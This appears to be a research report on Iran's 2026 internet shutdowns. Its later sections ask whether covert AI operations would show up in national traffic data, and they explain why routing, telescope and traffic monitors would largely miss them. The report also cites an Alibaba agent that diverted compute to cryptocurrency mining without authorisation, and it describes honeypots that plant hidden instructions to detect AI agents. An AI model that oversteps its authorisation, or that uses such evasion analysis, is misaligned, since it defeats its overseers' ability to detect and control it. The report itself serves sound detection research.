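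Many groups measured these shutdowns, and their results disagree more sharply than in any earlier case. In an internet scan at the end of June, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found 3.6 times as many Iranian hosts (addresses where something answers) as before the January shutdown. But Ohlsen reports that Cloudflare's traffic from Iran had settled at only about 59% of its earlier level.

### Why Iran kept its routes

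Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). Universities mostly use a separate gateway run by a research institute, IPM. Iran also has a domestic network, the National Information Network, which can keep local services running when foreign links are down. It uses private addresses that the public internet cannot reach, so observatories abroad cannot measure it directly.

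IODA compared Iran's national shutdowns since 2019, and later added the one that began in February 2026.

| Shutdown | Occasion | IPv4 routes | Replies to IODA's pings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Fuel-price protests | Operators withdrew many | Fell, at different times on different networks |
| September 2022 | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody | Dipped each night | Dipped each night, as mobile networks went off |
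| June 2025 | War with Israel | Largely unaffected | Almost disappeared |
| January 2026 | Protests over living costs | About 98% remained | About 3% remained |
| February to May 2026 | War with the US and Israel | Stayed steady | About 3% remained |

Withdrawing the IPv4 routes would have cut off ministries and state companies along with everyone else. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) argues that keeping the routes allowed filters at the border to let selected users through. Officials and state media figures had "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access. In April 2026 the government formally introduced Internet Pro, a paid service with similar access for approved businesses and professionals.

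This system was not fully in place in January, when even the domestic network failed for a time. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) compares the two shutdowns using Kentik's traffic records. Almost no traffic got into Iran during the first ten days of the January shutdown. More got through from the start of the second, and the volume grew through March and April, though in mid-March it was still less than 1% of normal.

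### The IPv6 warning

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that the 2026 shutdowns left routing monitors "blind". That is a fair description of 28 February but too strong for 8 January, when anyone watching the IPv6 routes had nearly five hours' warning. TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC, and Cloudflare recorded a 98.5% fall in announced IPv6 space at 11:50. Overall traffic did not start to collapse until 16:30 UTC (8 pm in Iran) and took more than two hours to reach almost zero.

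The loss of IPv6 did not itself take the country offline. Madory estimates that IPv6 normally carries less than 1% of the data entering Iran. Cloudflare's figure before the withdrawal was higher, at about 12% of human-generated traffic, probably because it counted requests instead of data volume. By either estimate, most people would have stayed connected.

IPv4 routing also changed that evening, when TIC dropped its links to several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, at 19:00 UTC. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the number of visible /24 blocks fell by about 12% before most returned. That should have triggered IODA's routing alert, which requires a fall of only 1%, but traffic had already stopped by then. Anyone relying on that alert alone would also have badly underestimated the shutdown.

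The IPv6 signal is an unreliable predictor. *Understanding the Sudden Drop in IPv6 Adoption in Iran* (Siddiqui, 2024) describes how nearly all of Iran's IPv6 space disappeared from the routing table in May 2024, but IODA's comparison includes no national shutdown that year. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) found no significant change in announced IPv4 or IPv6 space when the second shutdown began in February 2026. IPv6 had not returned to normal after January, so there was less of it left to withdraw. Including the correct warning in January, the signal predicted one shutdown, missed one and gave one false alarm.

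Aceto and colleagues looked for earlier signs in Cloudflare's data and found that automated programs made up a growing share of requests from 2 January. On 4 January, traffic that Cloudflare classed as human fell to about 35% of its peak. They suggest that connections were so slow and unstable that people gave up, while programs kept trying. Filterwatch had been collecting reports of local outages since 29 December, which supports this explanation. But Cloudflare's traffic peaks had recovered by 5 January and then exceeded expected levels, so anyone relying on national totals would probably have thought the trouble was over.

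Routing data were more useful for following individual networks. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, found that the state-owned Pars Oil and Gas Company had withdrawn its own routes every evening since 11 January and restored them the next morning. It was then offline from 28 February until 8 March. The state broadcaster, a target of air strikes, lost all its routes for 17 hours from 1 March. Neither outage would have stood out in the national total.

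### Scans, routing records and probes

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared three kinds of measurement, each of which can fail in a different way.

The daily counts of Iranian hosts come from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet and lists the addresses where some service replies. They cover 178 days between 1 January and 30 June, with a gap from 9 to 11 January. Turkey's count, used as a control, stayed at about 1.3–1.5 million, so a fault in Censys's scanning could not explain the collapse in Iran's count.

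For routing, they used archived snapshots from RIPE NCC to calculate what share of the IPv4 blocks registered to Iran had a route. Finally, they sent their own probes from rented servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. They tried to connect to one address in each announced block, 4,417 addresses in all, on two ports used for websites and one used by routers. A port is a numbered entry point for a particular service. They ran 169 rounds between 7 and 25 April, then probed about twice a day until late June.

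| | Before the January shutdown | During the second shutdown | After service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered IPv4 blocks with a route | 87.6% | about 85% | 86–87% |
| Probed addresses that answered | not measured | about 2% | about 10.5% |
| Hosts listed by Censys | 935,000 | 9,873 at the lowest | 3.34 million |

About 12–20% of Iran's registered blocks have no route even in normal times, so it is normal for only 85% to be routed. In November 2019, by contrast, the routed share fell from 85.1% to 54.7% as operators withdrew about 440 blocks.

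The study also reports that routes stayed in place in 2022, but its snapshots for that year are from midnight UTC, or 3:30 am in Iran, outside the hours of the nightly mobile curfew. IODA's continuous measurements showed routes dipping during the curfews. The evidence for a shutdown that relied only on discarding packets is therefore much stronger for 2025 and 2026 than for 2022.

Probes from each of the five cities got no reply from between 96.5% and 97.4% of the addresses. Faults on particular foreign routes would have produced larger differences between New York and Istanbul. Different kinds of Iranian operator also lost nearly all their listed hosts between 7 and 16 January, with falls of 98.7% at state telecoms companies, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. Bomb damage could hardly explain the same pattern in March, when nearly every category of network lost more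 than 95% of its hosts while the routes stayed up.

Even the lowest Censys count, 9,873 hosts on 18 March, is too high, because Censys keeps an address on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops answering. Of those hosts, 6,170 were waiting for removal, which leaves about 3,700 that were still responding.

### Three million hosts that did not exist

After each shutdown, Censys's count of Iranian hosts rose far above its old level and stayed there. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to port 5353, which printers and similar devices use to announce themselves on a home or office network. A scanner can send this port a standard query for available services, and if it gets any reply, it may list the address as a live host.

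To find out what was answering, they sent that query to all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected /24 blocks. About 93% of the addresses appeared to reply when the query came from four of the cities. The share was 67% from New York, because some queries got lost on the way. Yet only about 2% of the same addresses had a working web server, and at most 0.5% accepted SSH, a common way to log in to a computer remotely.

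Every reply was the same 46 bytes, which repeated the question and added no information. Thousands of real devices would have offered different services and returned different answers.

The researchers then asked about a random name that did not exist. They got no replies of this kind, so whatever was answering recognised one specific question. Addresses missing from Censys's list "answered" as often as those on it. So did 31 to 37 of the 39 tested addresses ending in 0 or 255, depending on the city. In a /24 network, the first of these identifies the network itself and the last sends a message to every device on it, so no single device can hold either one. (Some addresses with these endings are usable in larger networks, but that could not account for the identical replies.)

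The best explanation is that equipment on the path into Iran was replying on behalf of the addresses behind it. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka place this equipment at the national gateway. The uniform replies across separate networks support a shared location, but the tests did not identify the machine. Its purpose is also unknown. The replies could be a side effect of filtering, and they are not evidence that Iran was trying to fool anyone scanning its networks.

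About 89% of the hosts listed after the restorations belonged to this port-5353 group. Removing them from the 3.34 million leaves about 370,000, or 40% of the level before January. The true number could be higher because an address with a false reply on one port may have a real server on another.

An independent count from February supports this explanation. *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured* (Heywood and Martins, 2026) uses weekly pings by IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses. By the week of 26 January, the number of Iranian addresses answering pings was within a few per cent of its old level, and it stayed normal for four weeks. If 2.4 million more computers had come online, many of them should have answered pings too.

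False replies also created two apparent recoveries during the second shutdown. On 16 and 17 March, the number of hosts answering on port 5353 rose from about 4,500 to 35,700, while the number of real web servers stayed around 200. From 6 April to 19 May, the total number of answering hosts rose from about 11,000 to 73,000, mostly at universities, but the share of probed addresses that answered stayed at about 2%.

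Iran was reopening slightly that spring, but the rise in the Censys host count did not measure this. An analyst who relied on the count would have reached the right conclusion from false data. Madory's traffic records do show slow growth as more people and companies received permission to connect. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) also reports small increases in the use of Google Maps and in unsolicited traffic reaching its telescope, including from Irancell, a mobile operator that took part in Internet Pro.

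### Survivors outside Iran

Some of the hosts that kept answering through March and early April were listed as Iranian in location databases, but their traffic went through foreign carriers, so the shutdown did not reach them. To find them, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka examined the routes to each surviving network on five dates, including one before the January shutdown, and calculated how many passed through TIC or IPM. They checked the method on five networks already known to depend on TIC, and essentially all of those networks' routes passed through TIC or IPM on every date.

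| Network | Hosts present on at least 12 of 14 days | Routes passing through an Iranian gateway |
|---|---|---|
| MCCI, a mobile operator | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, a hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud, a cloud and content-delivery company | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea, which runs video sites | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1 | 512 | 0% |
| TCI, the main fixed-line provider | 418 | 100% |

ArvanCloud announces the same addresses from sites in several countries. A scanner in Europe normally reaches one of the foreign sites, so a reply doesn't show whether ArvanCloud's computers in Iran are working. Five of SabaIdea's 15 address blocks reached the internet through a British content-delivery network and stayed up, while the shutdown applied to the other ten.

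The full list of surviving networks has about 7,150 persistent hosts. About 1,650 of them (23%) belonged to networks that foreign traffic reached almost entirely outside Iran. Most of the hosts behind the Iranian gateways were operators' own equipment and hosting servers, so MCCI's 2,484 hosts were not 2,484 customers who were still online.

Heywood and Martins interpreted some of the same still-reachable networks differently. In mid-April, IPinfo's pings reached 103% of ArvanCloud's earlier footprint and 135% of Shiraz University's. They considered this consistent with the government's plan to give cloud companies and academics privileged access. Foreign hosting better explains ArvanCloud's result, since its routes also ran abroad before the shutdown.

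The university figures are harder to explain. Many university hosts in the Censys data were false, but those came from replies on port 5353, and IPinfo used ordinary pings. In Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's April probes, 13.3% of academic blocks returned error messages, while most other networks were silent. Equipment serving the universities may have been partly reachable, or it may have been sending false replies to pings too. Pinging university addresses known to be empty would help distinguish the two.

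### Eighty-six, 87 or 88 days

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say the second shutdown lasted 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May. Most other accounts give 88 days. The difference comes from the start date and how people count.

Traffic began to collapse at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, according to Cloudflare and Madory. Censys's data for that day still listed 3.47 million Iranian hosts, although four times as many hosts as usual had just stopped responding. On 1 March, 99.1% of the listed hosts were awaiting removal, so the researchers chose that as the first day of the shutdown. They interpret the change on 28 February as a partial shutdown, but Cloudflare saw traffic fall to well under 1% of its previous level that day. A delay in the daily scan is a better explanation, which makes 28 February the more likely start date.

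UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout* quotes NetBlocks announcing a partial restoration on "day 88, after 2,093 hours". Those hours equal 87 days and 5 hours, almost exactly the time from 07:00 UTC on 28 February to noon on 26 May. The restoration therefore came after 87 full days, on the 88th calendar day if 28 February counts as the first. Cloudflare (2026) gave 87 days in its first report on the restoration, while Ohlsen later used 88.

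The January shutdown is harder to date because different measurements recovered at different times.

| Sign of recovery in January | Date |
|---|---|
| Use of Google Search | 18 January |
| Sustained rise in IODA's telescope count | 24 January |
| Rise in hosts listed by Censys | 25 January |
| Sharp rise in replies to IODA's pings | 26 January, 22:00 UTC |
| Stronger recovery in Cloudflare's traffic | 27 January |

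Aceto and colleagues date the end of the shutdown to 18 January, which makes it ten days long. But the first recovery in international traffic was small and brief, and IODA thinks people were reaching Google Search through the domestic network. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the end to 25 January, and IODA later described the shutdown as lasting nearly 20 days. For someone trying to use the global internet, 26 or 27 January is the most reasonable end date, though many services remained blocked after that.

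Some of these sources also copied from one another, including their mistakes. Madory's long article on January converts 16:30 UTC to 7 pm in Iran, and Aceto and colleagues give the same time. Iran is three and a half hours ahead of UTC, so the correct time was 8 pm, which Madory had given on the day itself.

### How much came back in May

Iran's government announced that it was restoring internet access, so observers didn't need measurements to tell that the restoration was deliberate. On 25 May a committee under the first vice-president approved it by nine votes to two. The next day an administrative court ordered the committee's work suspended, but the reconnection continued. The measurements were more useful for judging how much service people received.

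| Measure | Level reported |
|---|---|
| NetBlocks, connectivity | 86% by 28 May |
| Kentik, traffic | about 40%, then about 60% by 28 May |
| Cloudflare, traffic | 40% at the peak on 26 May; as high as 90% later, then about 59% |
| Censys, listed hosts | about 360% by 30 June |

OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) explains the gap between the NetBlocks and Kentik figures. NetBlocks estimated how many devices could connect, while Kentik measured how much data moved. Both could be right if most people had a connection but a poor one.

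Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) supports this interpretation with reports from inside the country. People described slow, unstable connections, and some VPNs had stopped working. Google's verification codes were not arriving by text message, so many people could not log in to their accounts. Researchers at Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship, saw the number of connected users rise quickly while traffic stayed low.

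Filterwatch goes further, arguing that the authorities reopened enough of the network to make automated monitors register a recovery while keeping capacity tightly restricted. The difference between connections and traffic is well documented, but it doesn't establish that motive. The head of TIC said traffic would take several days to recover after such a long interruption, and at first it did keep rising. That explanation is weaker for the 59% that Cloudflare recorded later in the quarter, when continuing restrictions are a more plausible cause, though some users and businesses may also have moved to domestic services.

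The size of the recovery also depends on the baseline. Ohlsen notes that the later level was similar to traffic in February, between the two shutdowns, when access was already restricted. Iran's traffic had recovered almost fully relative to February, but to less than two thirds of its early January level.

Cloudflare's regional figures are also uncertain. On the first day of the restoration, Cloudflare placed 91.6% of Iran's requests in Tehran. The capital may have reconnected first, but the location data may also have assigned customers in other cities to Tehran, as can happen in Sudan and Myanmar.

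### One address per block

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested only one address in each announced block, which is the main weakness in their probing. They chose the same position in every block without first checking that anything there normally answered. A block of 1,024 addresses could contain hundreds of working computers and still count as silent because the chosen address was empty or behind a firewall. They also gave every block equal weight, whether it held 256 addresses or 65,536.

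The finding that 97% of addresses were silent is therefore less informative than it sounds. After service returned on 26 May, only about 10.5% of the probed addresses answered. Many of the rest would probably not have answered in normal times either, but probing began five weeks into the second shutdown, so there is no normal figure to compare with. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka interpret the remaining silence as continued blocking across much of Iran's address space, but blocked and unused addresses look the same in their data.

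Silence on all three ports can mean that the network is discarding packets, but a firewall or an empty address looks the same. An early version of the study treated the silence as definitive proof of discarding. The current version drops that claim and relies on the change over time. On 26 May, about 430 blocks changed state as seen from all five cities, while the share of blocks with a route moved by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence of a coordinated change that did not involve the routes.

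The probes ran only about twice a day, so they could place the change within an 18-hour window but could not show how abrupt it was. Finer data from Kentik and Lantern show that fixed-line networks began to recover at around noon UTC and mobile networks followed about four hours later.

IODA's pings are stronger evidence of how much connectivity Iran lost, because IODA chooses addresses that have answered before. The one-address probes helped check whether the rising Censys counts reflected a real recovery.

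## Would traffic from an AI operation stand out?

Iran's false hosts more than tripled a count of computers without any sign of new computers, so a rise in the same measurements may not mean new activity. An AI operation in a country at war would have to appear as a rise of some kind, and where to look for it depends on where the AI runs and what it does.

| Activity | Routing data and pings | Telescope | Cloudflare Radar |
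|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that run on computers abroad | No change | No change | More requests or bytes, if Cloudflare serves the AI company's site |
| Models on hardware in the country | A new route or responding block, if the site has its own public addresses | No change | Very little |
| Moving a large model file | No change in counts, though a full link delays replies | No change | More bytes but few extra requests, if Cloudflare serves the file |
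| Mass scanning or attacks | No change | More source addresses | More requests, if the targets use Cloudflare |

An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The entries are inferences from how each instrument works, not test results.

### Ten thousand agents

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token averages about four bytes. Suppose that 10,000 agents on computers abroad each write 100 tokens a second without pause, and that all of this text goes to the country:

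10,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 4 megabytes a second, or 32 Mbit/s.

Cloudflare reports that the Uganda Internet Exchange Point, where the country's networks hand data directly to one another, carried about 72 Gbit/s before the government's election shutdown in January 2026. The agents' text would be 0.04% of that. Cloudflare describes the figure as domestic traffic, so it leaves out the international links over which data from an AI company abroad would normally arrive. It still gives a useful sense of scale for a country of about 50 million people.

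Most AI services send far more than four bytes per token of a reply, because they wrap each piece in labels and formatting. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) measured 398 to 440 bytes per token in streamed replies. Tokens sent to the model took only 4.4 to 5.4 bytes each, because they travel in bulk. *NetEcho* (2025) found less wrapping, 102 bytes, in one set of recordings from the Chinese service DeepSeek.

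Agents also upload data. Many services require the software to resend the whole conversation with each request, and an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen sends screenshots. The rates in the last two rows below are invented but plausible.

| Assumption for 10,000 agents | Flow | Compared with 72 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes per token received | 32 Mbit/s | 0.04% |
| 4 bytes plus 102 bytes of wrapping | 0.85 Gbit/s | 1.2% |
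| 398–440 bytes per token received | 3.2–3.5 Gbit/s | 4.4–4.9% |
| 50,000 tokens sent every 30 seconds | 0.67 Gbit/s | 0.9% |
| One 500-kilobyte screenshot sent every 10 seconds | 4 Gbit/s | 5.6% |

Whether the traffic is detectable depends on the wrapping. If a country's daily traffic varies by 3%, as assumed in the Myanmar example, an analyst would need about 100 years of data on each side of the change for a rise of 0.04% to be twice the standard error. For a rise of 4.7%, four days on each side would be enough.

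Those four days would show only that traffic had risen, and only to someone with byte counts for the whole country. Cloudflare Radar covers only the traffic that Cloudflare handles. Rises of this size also have many innocent causes. Ohlsen found that traffic in most countries playing in the 2026 World Cup rose and fell with the match schedule.

AI traffic has no fixed balance of uploads and downloads to look for either. *MINT* (2026) cites industry reports that downloads make up 74% of AI traffic, but the share in its own measurements ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the type of content and the stage of the exchange.

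Ten thousand agents writing constantly would be a very large operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the largest attempt Anthropic has measured to copy its AI model, Claude, by collecting the model's answers. The attempt peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, at 440 bytes per token, the traffic would have been about 120 Mbit/s, or 0.17% of the Ugandan figure.

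The estimates could also be too high because the agents might do all their work in a foreign data centre. Only their instructions and reports would then cross the border, and the country's traffic would barely change.

### A model inside the country

Running models locally needs surprisingly little data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the case of 128 H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. Together they can read about 40,000 tokens a second. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, so 17 binary digits are enough to identify one:

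40,000 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits a second, or 85 kilobytes a second.

That is less than 1 Mbit/s for hardware worth millions of dollars. Even with the extra data that commercial services add, the traffic would be modest. If the model's users were also in the country, it might never reach an international link.

Power use would probably reveal such a site sooner than its traffic would. Each of these chips can draw 700 watts, so 128 of them need about 90 kilowatts before cooling. In a region where phone towers fail for lack of generator fuel, people would notice a building with that much reliable power. This is an inference, but it has some support from Myanmar's scam compounds, which were identified from satellite images and witness accounts.

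Training a model across several sites would produce far more traffic than running one, because the sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how each copy of the model should change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts this traffic at about 131 gigabytes a second without compression, around 1.5 million times the flow needed to run the model. That is over 1,000 Gbit/s, or nearly 15 times what the Ugandan exchange carried. A country with one or two damaged cables could not supply that much bandwidth. If better methods cut the traffic a thousandfold, the remaining 1 Gbit/s or so would be comparable to the agents' traffic and just as ambiguous.

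Moving a finished model is a one-off event. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 Gbit/s takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Packet headers add perhaps 5%, bringing the total to about 2.3 hours.

| Connection speed | Time for 1 terabyte, without headers | Compared with 72 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Mbit/s | 3.7 days | 0.03% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.14% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.4% |
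| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 14% |

The fastest transfer would stand out to anyone with complete traffic counts, but it could be over before the next hourly reading. On a low-capacity link it might also slow everyone else's connection, and IODA's measurements of reply times could show this. An observer would then see brief congestion, which many networks have every evening.

### Scanning that reaches the telescope

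Mass scanning is the activity that public instruments are best placed to catch. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and the telescope that IODA uses covers roughly 500,000 of them, or one in 8,600. If a computer contacts addresses at random, the chance that it has missed the telescope after *n* attempts is

(1 − 1/8,600)ⁿ.

After 40,000 attempts this is below 1%. A program making 1,000 attempts a second would get there in 40 seconds.

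IODA's published line would hardly move, however, because it counts the different addresses that send traffic from each country, not the number of packets. A busy scanner adds only one to the count, as do a thousand infected cameras behind a single shared address. An operation would raise the line noticeably only if it involved many machines with separate addresses.

Botnets, networks of hijacked devices under one person's control, do this. In 2016 the Mirai malware spread through hundreds of thousands of home routers, cameras and video recorders, and each infected device scanned random addresses for the next victim. Telescopes recorded the outbreak as it grew. Researchers could tell Mirai's scans from others because its programmers had put the target's address in a packet field that normally holds a random number.

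Botnets remain common. From July to September 2026, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attempts to overwhelm networks with traffic, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Attacks above 1 Tbit/s fell to 251 from 805 in the previous quarter, probably because law enforcement acted in March against four botnets, including Aisuru and KimWolf. New botnets, such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, have since appeared.

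A botnet could easily send more traffic than the ten thousand agents. If a million devices produced an attack of 1 Tbit/s and 1% of them were in Sudan, those 10,000 devices would send 10 Gbit/s out of the country, about three times the agents' traffic with full wrapping. A sudden burst of outgoing traffic is therefore more likely to come from hijacked cameras than from AI.

New scanning would also have to be picked out from a large volume of existing scanning. GreyNoise's *At the Edge* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a company that records scanning with its own sensors, counted 279.5 million sessions in one week of March 2026. SecurityWeek describes a campaign that probed more than 70 AI model services in 80,469 sessions over 11 days from 28 December 2025. At that rate, the campaign would make up about 0.02% of the March week's sessions.

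GreyNoise found the campaign anyway, because its sensors included decoy AI servers that recorded each visitor's requests. A network telescope does not reply to traffic, so it usually receives only the opening packet. Even with the fuller record, GreyNoise could only guess who was behind an earlier campaign against the same decoys, and thought security researchers or bug hunters were most likely.

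Intruders who choose their victims in advance have no reason to contact unused addresses, so the telescope would receive nothing from them.

### Conditions that would help an observer

A rise in traffic can be easier to spot in a country at war, because total traffic can fall so low that a modest addition becomes obvious. During Uganda's shutdown, the exchange carried only about 1 Gbit/s. If a country's international traffic fell to that level, an extra 3.3 Gbit/s would more than quadruple it, and the 32 Mbit/s of bare text would add 3%. In mid-March 2026, traffic into Iran was less than 1% of normal.

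Agents can also work through the night. If a country's traffic at 4 am is a quarter of its evening peak, a steady flow that adds 4.7% in the evening adds 19% before dawn. Averaging pre-dawn traffic over several weeks would make the increase clearer by smoothing out ordinary variation.

Having few providers also makes changes easier to spot. AdenNet has four /24 blocks, so one more would increase its total by 25%, compared with about 0.1% for YemenNet. An entirely new network is even easier to find, because it has to announce routes before anyone can reach it. Madory spotted AdenNet in the global routing table in 2018. A data centre that announced its own addresses from Sanaa or Port Sudan would probably attract the same attention.

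Each of these advantages has a practical limit. Iran's traffic grew during the second shutdown of 2026 as the government let more approved users connect, and any AI traffic on the same connections would have looked like traffic from more such users. Backups, security cameras and software updates also run at night, so night traffic alone would not indicate an AI operation. A site connected through an existing provider would add no new network to the routing table.

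### Alerts for falls, not rises

Engineers built the observatories to find losses. IODA's alert rules set only lower limits, so a doubling of any signal would not trigger an alert. Cloudflare's quarterly reviews have the same purpose, as the title *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) suggests.

Reversing the rules would not be difficult. The forecasting program that Guillot and colleagues proposed for telescope data already calculates a range that should contain 99.5% of normal readings, and it flags those below the range. It could also flag those above it, but this would produce many false alarms. If half of the normal readings outside the range are above it, each reading has a 0.25% chance of setting off a false alarm. With a reading every five minutes, a country would produce about five false alarms a week. Two hundred countries would produce more than 140 a day, which somebody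 would have to investigate.

Another difficulty in detecting a lasting rise is that IODA's seven-day median for pings would reflect the new level after half a week, just as it came to reflect the long blackouts in Zalingei and Sagaing.

Even a real rise in a signal may not reflect greater activity. On 5 May 2026, a faulty update at the registry for Germany's .de domain made many German sites unreachable. Ohlsen reports that lookups for .de addresses rose worldwide because computers could not store the failed answers and kept repeating the lookups. Syria's exam shutdowns caused a similar rise in lookups from the country, although hardly anyone there could load a page.

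APNIC's rankings are based on Google ads that users load, so APNIC would not count agents that only exchange text with a model's servers. Starlink climbed the rankings in Myanmar because people were viewing pages with those ads, and much of its apparent dominance in Yemen came from the disappearance of ads at another provider.

Encryption hides the content of traffic from the networks that carry it. Even without encryption, an observer who has only national totals could not read that content, because the totals combine everyone's films, phone updates and AI conversations into one number.

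AI traffic is also now an ordinary part of that number. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a study by the security firm Human Security of more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during the year. Over 95% of it involved shopping, media and travel services, and agents were still a tiny share. Growth in AI traffic from Myanmar or Sudan would therefore be unsurprising even if no unsanctioned operation were running there.

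### Amazon's damaged data centres

Cloudflare did detect damage to individual data centres in 2026. Drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. When Cloudflare's servers have no stored copy of a page, they fetch it from the customer's computers, which some customers rent from Amazon. From 1–2 March, Cloudflare found that more of its attempts to connect to Amazon's regions in the two countries were failing, and the failure rate stayed high for several days.

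Ohlsen found that web traffic to Amazon's Emirati region was still low in the second quarter. Amazon had said on 30 April that the region was damaged and could not reliably support customers.

Cloudflare could separate the Amazon region's traffic from everything else in the Emirates because Amazon publishes each region's addresses. Cloudflare also had earlier connections to compare with, and Amazon then explained the loss. Without the published addresses, the loss would have appeared only as a dip somewhere in the country's traffic.

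Analysts would have no list of addresses, no earlier record and no owner's statement for an unannounced AI site. They would also be looking for a rise in traffic, whereas Cloudflare had found a drop. If someone gave them the site's addresses, they could start measuring it in much the same way, but by then they would already know where it was.

### How investigators found AI-run operations

Published cases give a better idea of what exposes AI activity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early one. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators told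 Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, but their activity went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case, in which a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context points to the Houthis.

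Three copies of Claude, each writing 100 tokens a second at 440 bytes per token, would produce about 1 Mbit/s, which is less than a single video stream can use. No chart of Yemen's traffic could have revealed the work, however low the country's baseline was.

In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse. Outsiders have found a few cases too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Unit 42, a team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, identified the AI behind one attack campaign. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes an intruder who ran an AI hacking agent through one of the company's decoy servers.

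| Case | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Sustained activity on Claude accounts |
| Missile development in northern Yemen | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| 832 banned accounts | Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators |
| Unit 42's attack campaign | Logs and settings that the attacker had left exposed |
| Zenity's hacking agent | The decoy server's own records |

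None of these discoveries came from routing, telescope or national traffic data. This is only limited evidence that such data would miss an AI operation, because a developer's report covers the cases the developer found and can't show how many operations other methods caught or everyone missed.

People directed the operations in Anthropic's two detailed cases, so neither was an AI system acting entirely on its own. At least one AI system has done that on a small scale. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists an Alibaba agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining without authorisation.

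Developers' records also have gaps. Anthropic can observe only how Claude is used. Someone with a stolen access key appears in the records as the key's owner, and one activist's campaign against European political organisations ran for a month on stolen keys. By the time Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, the group had already built simulation software that worked offline.

### Bot counts and decoys

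Cloudflare Radar publishes separate figures for AI bots, mostly the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. Cloudflare can recognise these crawlers by the names in their requests, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. They usually run in their owners' data centres, so their requests reveal little about activity in Sudan or Yemen. An AI agent that uses an ordinary browser may not send a distinctive name.

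Radar also estimates how much of a country's traffic comes from automated programs of any kind. That share can rise because people have gone offline. Suppose programs make 20 of every 100 requests and people make the other 80. If a failing network cuts human requests to 35% of their old level, or 28, the programs' share rises from 20% to 42%, although they send no more requests than before. Something like this probably happened in Iran in early January 2026, when Aceto and colleagues saw the automated share grow.

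Decoys, or honeypots, can identify an AI agent much more directly. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten addresses. In the text that visitors received, they hid instructions for AI models, including one to run a meaningless command, "cat8193". An ordinary attack program would not run the command because it cannot interpret the text. A human could run it but would need time to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

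In about three months, the servers for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, eight of which might have come from AI agents. In one of the eight, the pauses between commands were often longer than ten seconds, so a person was probably typing. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions, with 14 possible agents and three that had passed both tests.

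The numbers could be low because few agents were attacking random servers, or because many ignored the hidden instructions. Reworr and Volkov also caution that their servers received only a narrow slice of the world's attack traffic. The latest figures are a year old, which is a long time given how much Anthropic found in 2026.

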